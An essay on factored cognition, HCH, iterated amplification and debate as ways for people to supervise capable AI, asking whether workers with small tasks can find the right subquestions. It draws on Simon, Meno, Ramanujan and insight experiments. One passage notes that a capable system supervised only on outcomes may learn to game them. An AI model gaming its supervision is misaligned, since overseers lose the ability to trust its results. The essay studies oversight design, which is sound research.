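# Exploratory search, insight and the problem of knowing which subquestion to ask

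## What does it mean to split a problem into subquestions?

A decomposition splits a problem into subproblems whose answers together give an answer to the whole. A subquestion is one of those subproblems, stated so that someone can work on it separately. Programmers and managers decompose problems every day. Since the mid-2010s, some AI safety researchers have proposed supervising very capable AI systems by breaking tasks that no person could judge as a whole into questions small enough for a person to judge each one. This depends on finding the right questions. In research, or in the search for a hard proof, people often learn which questions were useful only after trying things for a long time, or after a sudden change in how they see the problem. Researchers disagree about whether a procedure built out of small questions can find the useful ones.

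### A split that everyone knows

Long multiplication is about the easiest case. To multiply 47 by 36, break each number into tens and units and multiply the pieces:

- 47 × 36 = 1410 + 282 = 1692
  - 47 × 30 = 1200 + 210 = 1410
    - 40 × 30 = 1200
    - 7 × 30 = 210
  - 47 × 6 = 240 + 42 = 282
    - 40 × 6 = 240
    - 7 × 6 = 42

Someone working out 7 × 30 doesn't need to know that it is part of 47 × 36. The rule (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd guarantees that correct pieces add up to a correct total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the seven lines contains a mistake that a checker can find by looking at that line and the answers directly below it. Nobody has to think about what to ask, because the digits determine the split. The same rule turns the product of two forty-digit numbers into 1,600 products of single digits.

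Other splits are just as easy to find but give a weaker guarantee that the answers will combine into a solution. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, part of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of summarising a book by summarising each chapter, so that the table of contents supplies the subquestions. The chapter summaries may not add up to a good summary of the book, because a theme that each chapter only hints at could be missing from all of them.

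### Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification

The non-profit research group Ought studied how far this can go. Its *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as sophisticated thinking done through many small, mostly independent tasks, each given to a worker who does not know the big picture. The group asks readers to imagine what they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, and then what they could answer if they could also hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of subjective time and 100 more copies to call on. Those two levels add up to 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a working year, though no helper thinks for more than 15 minutes.

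In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) described a set-up in which each worker sits in a "workspace" that holds one question, and may write notes, ask subquestions or reply. A different worker takes each subquestion in a separate workspace and sees only what the question contains. Questions can include pointers to large objects, such as a whole book, which the worker opens piece by piece. Like a programming language, this set-up can run any algorithm. Ought observed that if it fails on some problem, the reason will therefore be that workers doing short tasks could not come up with the right program, since the set-up could have run it. The group later said it would define factored cognition as the research question of whether and how complex thinking breaks into small meaningful pieces. It has also tried the idea on people, with programmers solving puzzles in relay.

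HCH, which stands recursively for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of such a tree. In it, a person has a question-answering machine that answers each question exactly as she would if she had the machine too. She therefore consults a copy of herself, who consults further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, but it precisely describes what a person's judgment would amount to with unlimited help from more of the same judgment.

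Iterated amplification trains a real model towards something like HCH. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) begin with a person H and a model X that answers at random. H receives a question, asks X several subquestions one after another, and combines the replies into an answer. X then learns to predict that answer from the question alone, and the cycle repeats with the improved X. X always has something better to imitate as long as H with a few copies of X does a little better than X alone.

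### Why supervisors wanted small tasks

The first reason to split a problem is that its parts may be easier to check than the whole. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person may judge the overall choice poorly, and evidence about which design served the city better arrives only after about ten years, so there is little to train a model on. But a person might well be able to judge an estimate of construction cost or a comparison of waiting times, and then decide how to weigh them. Ought later drew a more general distinction between process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of reasoning, and outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result, which a capable system may learn to game. Ought recommended process-based systems for tasks where outcomes are unavailable, such as long-range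 forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research.

The second reason is training data. A record of someone thinking for a month contains very little that a model could imitate step by step, whereas a record of thousands of short tasks shows what the worker saw and did in each one. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems to measure how far splitting could reduce the data needed. In one, the model has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle. For 32 shuffles, the question splits into where the first 16 send the item and where the next 16 send it from there. Training on correct final answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification reached similar accuracy with 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the replies, depending on the problem.

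In those experiments, the researchers wrote each decomposition into a program beforehand, so no person did any of the splitting. They say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They still expected the saving to carry over, because decomposing a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without the model's help. They also pointed out that a split need not be efficient, or even very good. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something to learn from. That is a fair reply to the complaint that teams waste effort, but it assumes that some helpful split comes to mind at every stage.

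Their sketch for the transit system shows where this might get harder. It opens with three subquestions about the designs' usefulness, their cost, and any risks or problems that deserve a closer look. Usefulness and cost branch into seventeen smaller questions at the bottom of the tree, but the sketch stops before it breaks down the risks. A likely reason is that the parts of a construction budget are familiar, while what to ask about an unforeseen problem depends on what the problem turns out to be.

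### Two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis

Informally, the factored cognition hypothesis is that recursive splitting can reduce any task to pieces a person can handle. It has two more precise forms, which have different requirements.

In its HCH form, the hypothesis is that HCH correctly answers every question in some class of interest. A full statement must also specify who the person is, how long each copy may work and how much the copies may write to one another, since the hypothesis could be true for a patient mathematician with an hour but false for a tired one with five minutes.

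In a related proposal called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. In an idealised version, the first debater states an answer and a list of claims that support it, including the claim that the others together imply the answer. The second debater picks one claim to contest. The first debater either supports that claim in the same way or stops, and the judge then tries to verify the last contested claim. Beth Barnes, who has worked on debate, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has a tree in mind and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a determined opponent cannot find a flaw, the judge has grounds to trust the whole tree after inspecting one small part of it.

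Under the debate form of the hypothesis, every question has a tree that supports the correct answer and in which the judge can verify every leaf. One can build the set of qualifying answers in stages. Let V₀ be the set of statements the judge can verify directly. V₁ adds every statement that has a supporting list drawn entirely from V₀, V₂ adds every statement that has one drawn entirely from V₁, and so on. The hypothesis holds if the correct answer to each question is in Vₙ for some finite n.

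This construction doesn't specify how anyone finds the supporting lists. For example, a debater who knows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can offer the judge an easy tree: multiply together any finite list of primes and add one; no prime on the list divides the result; so some prime is missing from the list. A worker in HCH who has never seen the proof receives only the question of whether the primes run out, and she has to think to ask how one might make a new prime from a finite list of old ones.

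Suppose a question has a million possible splits, only one of which leads to easy subquestions, and a worker has time to consider a hundred chosen at random. The good split exists, so the debate form of the hypothesis is satisfied, but the worker has only a one in ten thousand chance of finding it. HCH is large enough to divide the million candidates among ten thousand workers, and this would work provided that the worker who met the good split recognised it. That would be a search rather than the orderly splitting used in long multiplication.

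### Problem spaces, and problems without one

Computer scientists describe a search by its problem space, which consists of the states the solver may consider, the moves between them, and a test for whether the goal has been reached. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A state records how many of each are on the near bank and where the boat is, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. There are five possible boatloads, and the goal is to empty the near bank. The simplest method, generate and test, is to make a move, check the result, and repeat. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. With five boatloads to try at each crossing, there are 5¹¹, or about 49 million, sequences of that length, but a solver who recognises states already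 visited never has to examine more than 32 states. The puzzle is easy because someone has already defined what counts as a state.

How many problems come with a space like this? The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, set out six conditions. A problem is well structured to the extent that:

1. there is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
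2. some problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might consider on the way;
3. the space can also represent the moves, including moves that the solver might consider but that turn out to be illegal;
4. it can represent any knowledge that the solver might acquire about the problem;
5. if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of that world accurately;
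6. all of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

Ill-structured problems are simply the rest. For Simon the boundary was vague, and it moved with the power of the solver.

Even proving a theorem in formal logic, which seems well structured, may fail the fourth condition. A mechanical proof checker satisfies the first. But a person looking for a proof may reason about the logic from outside or borrow from the proof of another theorem, and the original problem didn't list those resources. Simon wrote that what people call ingenuity generally means going beyond the original space in this way.

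Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a definite test for a good house, and no one could list beforehand every structure and material the architect might think of. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. At any moment the architect faces a fairly well-structured task, such as choosing a heating system, so Simon called the problem well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. The architect makes these splits along the way, when some feature of the half-finished design brings a relevant fact or requirement to mind. A later decision may undo an earlier one, and the order in which the architect works on the parts affects the final design.

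Simon drew the optimistic conclusion that if expert designers get by with ordinary problem solving plus a large memory that keeps revising the problem, machines should need no fundamentally new mechanism to do the same. He granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. But he argued against the stronger view that structuring is all the real work, repeating a point he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. If that view were right, a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the structure would already be in place for the rest. The argument is a good one, but it concerns the tasks after the first, so it leaves open how much of the work on the first task goes into finding the structure.

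The architect can split "house" into parts because architects have designed many houses and their training covers the usual parts. A mathematician facing a conjecture that no known method has settled may not know any usual parts, and a tree of 15-minute workers given the same conjecture may not either. Who or what supplies the split when nobody knows one in advance?

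## Why might you need the answer before you can choose the subquestions?

Plato raised a version of this problem in the *Meno*, which he probably wrote in about 385 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*. Socrates and a visitor named Meno have failed to define virtue. When Socrates suggests that they look for the definition together, Meno asks how anyone can search for something he does not know at all, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, which Haslanger quotes in translation in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*: nobody needs to look for what he already knows, and nobody can look for what he does not know, "for he does not know what to look ...". Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* gives the example of someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is, and so cannot tell whether it is a polygon with 1,000 angles or 1,001.

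The usual reply is that people seldom start from nothing. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, argues that Plato's own solution relies on distinguishing knowledge from true belief, since someone who lacks knowledge of a thing may still have true beliefs about it and can use them to search. People can also often recognise an answer they could not have specified. Most people cannot name two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 and 97 are correct.

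Recognising a useful step towards the answer can be harder than recognising the answer itself. One good subquestion for factoring 8051 is how far it lies below the next square number. The next square is 8100, or 90², and the gap is 49, or 7², so 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Someone who has not seen the trick has no reason to prefer this question to a dozen others until she finds that the gap is also a square. She could also divide by each prime in turn and succeed on the 23rd, so a poor choice of question here would delay her by a few minutes.

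Later in the dialogue, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy guesses four feet, which gives four times the area, and then three feet, which gives nine square feet instead of eight. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square and asks for the area of the square built on it. The boy counts the triangles in that square and gets eight square feet. Plato offers the scene as evidence that the soul already holds such knowledge and recollects it. The scene also shows a problem broken into subquestions, all of which the boy answers himself. But Socrates chose the subquestions already knowing the solution, and the boy's own guesses were not leading him to the diagonal.

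### The objection in premises

The objection to factored cognition can be put like this:

1. To solve a problem by factored cognition, some worker has to choose subquestions whose answers lead to a solution.
2. For some important problems, most of the available subquestions lead nowhere, and the statement of the problem does not show which ones are useful.
3. For those problems, nobody can reliably pick out the useful subquestions without an understanding that comes only from long exploration or from insight, when much of the problem is already solved.
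4. Workers who each have little time and little context cannot reach that understanding, either alone or together.
5. So factored cognition cannot reliably solve those problems.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The argument depends on how late the understanding comes and whether many small contributions could add up to it.

People who make this objection often conflate three claims. The strongest is that **no good decomposition exists**, because however you split the problem, some piece remains too hard for any worker. A weaker claim is that **a good decomposition exists, but nobody can find it until near the end** of the work. The weakest is that **workers can find a good decomposition, but only with a great deal of work**.

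The difference matters for supervision. If no good decomposition exists, debate and HCH both fail, because even a debater who knows the answer has no tree of subquestions to show the judge. If a good decomposition exists but can be found only after the answer, debate can still work, as with Euclid's proof about primes. If the obstacle is the work needed to find the decomposition, what matters is how much work that takes, and computer scientists have some formal results on when choosing a split is as hard as solving the problem.

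The strongest claim, that some problems can't be broken into subquestions at all, is usually false for proved theorems in mathematics. The lines of a sufficiently detailed proof are such a breakdown, and a checker can verify them one at a time. The dispute is about whether someone can find those steps before having the proof.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the standard example of someone who reached answers without visible steps. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) repeats a well-known story about him solving a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. What are n and x? Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on)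 that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

Anyone who knows the solution can split it up easily:

- The condition on the two totals simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2.
- Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.
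- The fraction (2n + 1)/2x must therefore be very close to √2. The continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) produces the best approximations to √2, which after 1 run 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on.
- Every second fraction in that list, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation. The only one that puts n between 50 and 500 is 577/408, which gives n = 288 and x = 204.

A student could check each of these steps without knowing how anyone thought of them. Someone who had never heard of continued fractions could also find 288 by testing all 451 street lengths, and 451 workers could test one each. But this testing would solve only the puzzle as set, not the general problem whose solution astounded Mahalanobis.

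Zhu disputed the strong claim that HCH could "epistemically dominate" other reasoners, meaning roughly that it would know whatever they could be said to know. Suppose an AI theorem-prover reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu agreed that explicit verbal breakdowns can verify such results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of the roughly 3,900 that Ramanujan compiled. But Zhu saw no reason to expect verbal breakdowns to reproduce the intuitions behind the results, and pointed out that no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. This supports the claim that good decompositions exist but come too late to help find the answer. The evidence is weaker than it may look, because HCH would need to match only Ramanujan's results and could reach them some other way. Zhu did think that HCH would have to replicate the intuitions, but allowed that this might be a misunderstanding.

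Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, recast the objection in a comment on Zhu's post as one about how much computation HCH would need. He guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeeded, and then reason the same way. He found it plausible that HCH could do this, but not that it could do it quickly. Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, had assumed that matching a computation of size N would take a budget of kN for some small constant k. Dai thought the computation required could easily be super-linear, meaning that it outgrows every fixed multiple of N, or even super-polynomial, meaning that it outgrows every fixed power of N. For N = 1,000 and k = 10, Christiano's budget is 10,000 steps, whereas N² is a million steps and 2ᴺ is a number with 302 digits. Dai's reason was that the workers might first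 have to develop a good theory of how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics in order to understand what the prover was doing. He didn't estimate the actual growth rate, so his comment shows only that the assumption of a small constant needs an argument. Christiano has replied to worries of this kind that search plus evaluation can take the place of insight.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argues in *Intuition* that there is nothing special about Ramanujan's flashes. People say "intuition" when they cannot explain a result afterwards, but they are no more aware of how they catch a ball or picture a hammer. Harth uses the term "cognitive primitives" for the operations a mind performs in what seems like one step. A chess master has primitives for judging positions, and Ramanujan had some for continued fractions.

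On this view every worker in HCH uses intuition all the time, but Harth points out that nobody can decompose a primitive. The workers must either learn new primitives, which may take years of practice, or manage with those they have. The person in HCH can be an expert, but the tree cannot then extend her expertise very far. If Harth is right, a mathematician with the wrong training might never think of the good split, however many copies of her there are.

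### Lawyers, start-ups and 2¹⁰⁰ workers

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader case against "problem factorization", the use of decomposition as a safety strategy. He called his post an uncharitable rant that set out his intuitions rather than his considered view. He nicknamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly people split up intellectual work.

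Wentworth's examples are pairs of people who each have half the relevant knowledge. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in law would write a much better contract than the two of them together. If they could divide the work cleanly, they would do just as well. He has seen the same thing in start-ups, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer working with a programmer. He also cites Ought's relay experiment, in which programmers mostly failed to build on one another's notes.

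When a reader objected that companies clearly achieve more than individuals do, Wentworth agreed that some work can be split up well, such as work on production lines. But a safety strategy has to work on every subproblem it meets, and he argued that a single subproblem that people cannot split would ruin it. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 1,000 subproblems, each with an independent 99.9% chance of splitting well. The chance that all of them do is about 37%, though it would be higher if workers could notice a bad split and try again.

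Most of Wentworth's evidence supports the claim that choosing subquestions without knowing the answer leads to worse results. The owner and the lawyer produce a contract, but it is worse than one an expert would write. He suspects that people could not find a way to split some problems, but none of his examples is a problem that nobody could split even with hindsight.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a tree of AI workers would differ from a company in several ways:

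- Employees often do not share the aims of their organisation, whereas the workers in a tree would be identical copies of a system trained to do the task. Wentworth answered that if the system imitates people, it may imitate their institutional failings too.
- Because every worker is the same model, designers can develop an elaborate protocol once and reuse it everywhere. A company has to teach its protocol to each new employee. Wentworth accepted this, and said that in that case it ought to be central to the proposals and people ought to test it.
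- If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that scale helps only if a slightly larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one, but he expected that it would.

Wei Dai argued that economists usually explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one person would have few such conflicts. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who nearly all shared the same goals, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a house whose members trusted one another but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about risk. They stopped negotiating when they set a price of one dollar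 on each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had never disagreed much about goals, but explaining to everyone else what a given outing was worth or how much risk it carried took a lot of work.

Shah's points about protocols and shared aims are good replies to the claim that decomposition is too inefficient. They do less to explain how a tree would find a subquestion that none of its workers is likely to think of. Scale might help it find one, but Shah said he raised scale mainly as a reason not to put too much weight on intuitions like the one about Ramanujan.

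### Splits that look unwise in retrospect

An engineer in the same discussion wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time instead, he wrote, the project would collapse under "unwise-in-retrospect task-splittings". In his last job he had worked on algorithms, lasers, chips and user requirements all at once, without being the best person at any of them. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and some chip problems went away when he realised that the users needed something slightly different from what everyone had assumed.

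A manager who gives the laser to one team and the algorithm to another has split the work sensibly, as far as she can tell on the first day. Once the device is finished, she could probably describe it as a set of parts, each with its own specification, and those parts would have been the right way to divide the work. This is good support for the claim that the right split exists but is found late. It is only one engineer's experience, though it will be familiar from other projects, such as renovating a kitchen.

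Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber went further in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy "wicked", partly because a planner cannot state such a problem fully without already having ideas about its solution. For example, if the cause of poverty is a weak regional economy, the planner needs to ask about investment and jobs. If the cause is a lack of skills, she needs to ask about schools, and then about what is wrong with them. Each statement of the problem already points to a remedy, so the planner cannot gather the facts first and solve the problem afterwards.

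Simon's architect also discovers requirements along the way, and Simon thought ordinary problem solving could cope with that. Rittel and Webber were less hopeful because wicked problems have no definitive test of success, and every serious attempt at a solution has consequences that the planner cannot undo. A city cannot build a motorway as a trial and then reverse its effects. The usual reply to Meno helps little here, since people may disagree about whether they have found the answer even after seeing it. Of these arguments, this one comes closest to showing that no good decomposition exists. It does not carry over to theorems, where a proof checker can verify a solution and a failed attempt wastes only time.

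### Is understanding itself made of small questions?

Harth questioned this objection in a later essay, conjecturing that coming to understand a problem is also a factored process. Someone choosing a present for a friend might start by asking what her hobbies are. After thinking of several presents, the giver notices that the friend could choose equipment for her hobbies better than the giver can, and so asks what she likes but knows little about. Nobody would have begun with that question, but each step towards it was small. If all understanding grows like this, there is no separate stage of insight that people cannot reach through small questions, and the fourth premise is much less appealing.

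Harth still ended up pessimistic about HCH. In his example each question depends on the answers before it, so the thinker has to alternate between asking and answering. A person who thought for a hundred years could do that millions of times, while a worker with an hour can do it perhaps twenty times. The worker gets much better answers, because a whole subtree of workers contributes to each one, but Harth doubted that this would make up for having so few rounds.

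In Harth's simple model, each answer increases the thinker's understanding by a fraction c, so a thinker who starts with one unit has (1 + c)ᵗ units after t questions. Suppose the worker in HCH gains 50% from each of twenty answers. She ends with 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 units. Suppose the long thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each answer, 0.05%, but asks a million questions. He ends with 1.0005 to the power of a million, or about 10²¹⁷ units. These numbers are only illustrative, and Harth acknowledged that real progress comes in jumps. The model also assumes that each answer from a subtree adds a fixed fraction to what the worker already understands. If a subtree could explore for a long time and return a much better way of seeing the problem, one answer might add far more than 50%.

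Harth's conjecture therefore suggests that a good decomposition exists but that people find it late. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show a tree of people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, if the workers were new to the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the essays, he would have put the chance at 50 to 60%. He was more hopeful about debate, because a debater can start out knowing the best subquestions.

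His other evidence came from observing his own thinking. He argued that people would never get stuck if they could always find another useful subproblem, yet he sometimes got stuck himself. When he did, he wanted another way of looking at the whole problem rather than the solution to some subproblem.

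## What happens when a person suddenly sees how to solve a problem?

Psychologists have studied the experience Harth described, of getting stuck and then needing another way to look at the problem, for about a century. They call a solution an insight when it follows a change in how the person represents the problem, and such solutions often feel sudden. A classic example is the mutilated chessboard, which has two opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The problem is to work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board.

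An obvious way to start is to try placing dominoes. Every attempt leaves at least two squares bare, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the next one will fail too. The number of possibilities also grows very quickly with the size of the board. Dominoes can cover an intact 4 × 4 board in 36 ways, a 6 × 6 board in 6,728 ways and an 8 × 8 board in 12,988,816 ways. A trial-and-error search of the cut board grows in much the same way.

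A person who considers the colours of the squares can answer the question immediately. Two opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and therefore can't cover this board. The same argument works for any board with an even number of squares along each side.

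Both approaches break the puzzle into subquestions. In the first, you pick a square and ask what happens if its domino is horizontal and what happens if it is vertical. The answers combine to solve the puzzle, and a checker could verify each one, but each subquestion is nearly as hard as the original. In the second, you ask how many squares of each colour remain and how many of each a domino covers. A child could answer both, but the puzzle is stated only in terms of squares and dominoes, so somebody has to think of asking about colour.

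In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people the puzzle on boards that made the two kinds of square more or less noticeable. One board was blank, one had ordinary colours, and the other two had words on alternate squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People solved the puzzle fastest with "bread" and "butter" and slowest with the blank board. Ordinary colours show the decisive fact, but people expect to see them on a chessboard. The words "bread" and "butter" are unexpected there and are a familiar pair, so they make the two kinds of square more noticeable.

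Theories that treat thinking as search had made little progress in explaining insight, but Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2004), in *What makes an insight problem?*, count Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception. In Kaplan and Simon's account, the solver still searches, but for a better representation of the problem instead of a better placement of the dominoes. One way to narrow that search is to notice what all the failed attempts have in common. Whenever a solver places 30 dominoes, the two bare squares have the same colour, so the failed attempts may lead the solver to ask about colour.

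### Why people get stuck on easy problems

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson argues that people get stuck on puzzles they are able to solve because of how they first represent the problem. That representation comes from past experience and limits which solutions they consider. If none of those works, they run out of ideas. A different representation can bring other knowledge to mind, and the solution may then follow quickly.

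*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) described two ways in which a solver's representation of a problem might change. The solver may drop an assumption about what counts as a solution, as when someone facing a locked door in an emergency stops looking for a key and looks for an axe. Or the solver may break a familiar visual pattern into parts, for example by seeing an X as two separate sticks.

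They tested this with false equations made of matchsticks, which solvers had to correct by moving one stick. School arithmetic teaches people not to change numbers arbitrarily. Knoblich and colleagues expected people to drop that assumption fairly easily, to find it harder to accept changing a plus or minus sign, and to find it hardest to accept an equation that calculates nothing. They also expected VII to come apart more easily than X, because its parts are themselves numerals. Twenty students worked through two blocks of problems, with new equations of the same types in the second block:

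| False equation | Solution | What the solver has to accept | Median time, first block | Median time, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Changing a number | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | Changing a number and a sign | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Changing a sign, and an equation that calculates nothing | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |
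| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Changing a number by taking an X apart | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |

Every problem needed exactly one move, so the number of steps can't explain these differences. Thirty-eight other people, working on different equations, showed the same pattern.

The drop from 300 seconds to 10 does not mean that everyone had an insight. The experimenters revealed the solution to students who ran out of time, so many had been told the trick before they started the second block. This is partly good news for factored cognition, because one worker could pass on the advice "try turning the plus sign into an equals sign" in a single line, and the next could use it immediately. But someone has to find the trick first, and at least half the students did not find it in five minutes.

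### Search that changes course

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001) proposed instead that people search in an ordinary way and change course when they stop making enough progress. They applied this explanation to the nine-dot problem, in which the solver must join a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. In *Training for Insight*, Kershaw and Ohlsson put the success rate at under 5% for students given a few minutes. The solution needs lines that run past the edge of the square and turn where there is no dot.

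On MacGregor's account, solvers draw each line through as many dots as they can and look only one to four lines ahead. They compare their progress with a target, which is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. Suppose someone starts along the top of the square:

- With nine dots and four lines, the target is 2.25 dots per line. The top row takes three.
- With six dots and three lines left, the target is two. The right-hand side takes two more.
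- With four dots and two lines left, the target is still two. The bottom takes two more.
- Two dots remain, the centre and the middle of the left side, and no single line from the bottom left corner passes through both.

Solvers see nothing wrong until the last line. They start to consider lines that leave the square only when they see that every available line will fall short, and even then only sometimes.

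If this is right, solvers should do better when they run into trouble sooner. MacGregor and his colleagues tested this by supplying the first line. People solved the problem more often when that line stayed inside the square than when it went outside, even though a line going outside seems to give the trick away. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, asked people to join the dots with only three lines. Each line must then cross three new dots, and the second line can't do that inside the square, so solvers miss the target almost at once. Twenty-four of 69 people solved this version, compared with 9 of 67 for the usual one, even though it needs longer lines and sharper angles.

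Other experiments favour Ohlsson. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich used matchstick problems that needed two moves and varied both how much the solver had to change the representation and how well ordinary search rules worked. Success depended strongly on the change of representation and hardly at all on the search rules. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a test of 168 people on a puzzle about rearranging sticks that form squares. Hints about where to search and how to see the problem each did little alone, but together they raised the success rate. The accounts are therefore compatible, since slow progress may explain when people abandon an approach, and the representation explains why that approach could not have worked.

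Neither theory explains where people find the new idea. Ormerod and colleagues make this criticism of both, although two of them helped to develop one of the theories. They point out that the range of ideas someone might try is in principle infinite, and suggest that people look first in the statement of the problem, then in their own failed attempts, and only later in memory or their surroundings. For instance, a solver might make two failed drawings that each cross off five dots with two lines, one turning at a right angle and the other at 45 degrees. Comparing them shows her that angles and line lengths can vary, which gives her something new to try.

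Their evidence for this is suggestive. After working on the three-line problem and then seeing its solution, 29 of 69 people solved the four-line problem. Working on the four-line problem first gave no such advantage on the three-line one. Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that four lines may simply make people think of the four sides of a square. But if they are right about failed attempts, a worker given a fresh question without a record of what others tried lacks some of the best material for a new idea.

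### Can people tell that they are getting close?

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked students to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a line running from cold to hot. Ratings on algebra problems rose gradually during the last minute before a correct answer, while ratings on insight problems rose very little until the answer arrived. The researchers compared these rises using a correlation that would be 1 if every algebra problem showed a bigger rise than every insight problem, and 0 if there were no tendency either way. It averaged 0.35 across 39 students, so the tendency was clear but had many exceptions.

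In an earlier experiment, Metcalfe found that on 78% of correctly solved problems, people's ratings of how close they were to the solution rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before they solved the problem. Ratings rose more steadily when people went on to give a wrong answer.

Metcalfe and Wiebe also asked students to rank the problems beforehand by how likely they were to solve them. The correlation between ranking and success was 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight problems, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Students expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%. The group's success rate on each problem predicted whether a given student would solve it far better than the student's own ranking did, with a correlation of 0.77.

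This makes it hard to report progress to a supervisor. A supervisor who stops everyone with nothing to report after ten minutes will stop some people who would have found the answer a minute later. Rewarding steadily rising confidence will sometimes reward a mistake. It would be better to base the time limit on how other people did on similar problems, but a new research problem has no such record. These findings come from short riddles with a four-minute limit, and the ratings measure only how close people felt. Someone who has ruled out several bad approaches may have made progress without feeling any closer.

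The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. When 51 people tried to explain 32 short films of magic tricks, they gave similar ratings of how close they were to a solution whether or not they said it had come by insight. Explanations that people attributed to insight were more often correct, and people were more confident in them. But confidence predicted accuracy better for the other explanations, so a supervisor should still check a sudden answer, which takes only a few seconds for the chessboard problem.

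### Does the right hint do the work?

Giving people hints directly tests whether they mainly lack the right question. In the radiation problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

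*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether a story could help people work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. In the story, a general has to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive at the same time. The matching solution is to aim weak rays at the tumor from several directions. In one experiment, 8% of people who had not read the story found this solution, compared with 76% of those who read it and were told that it might help.

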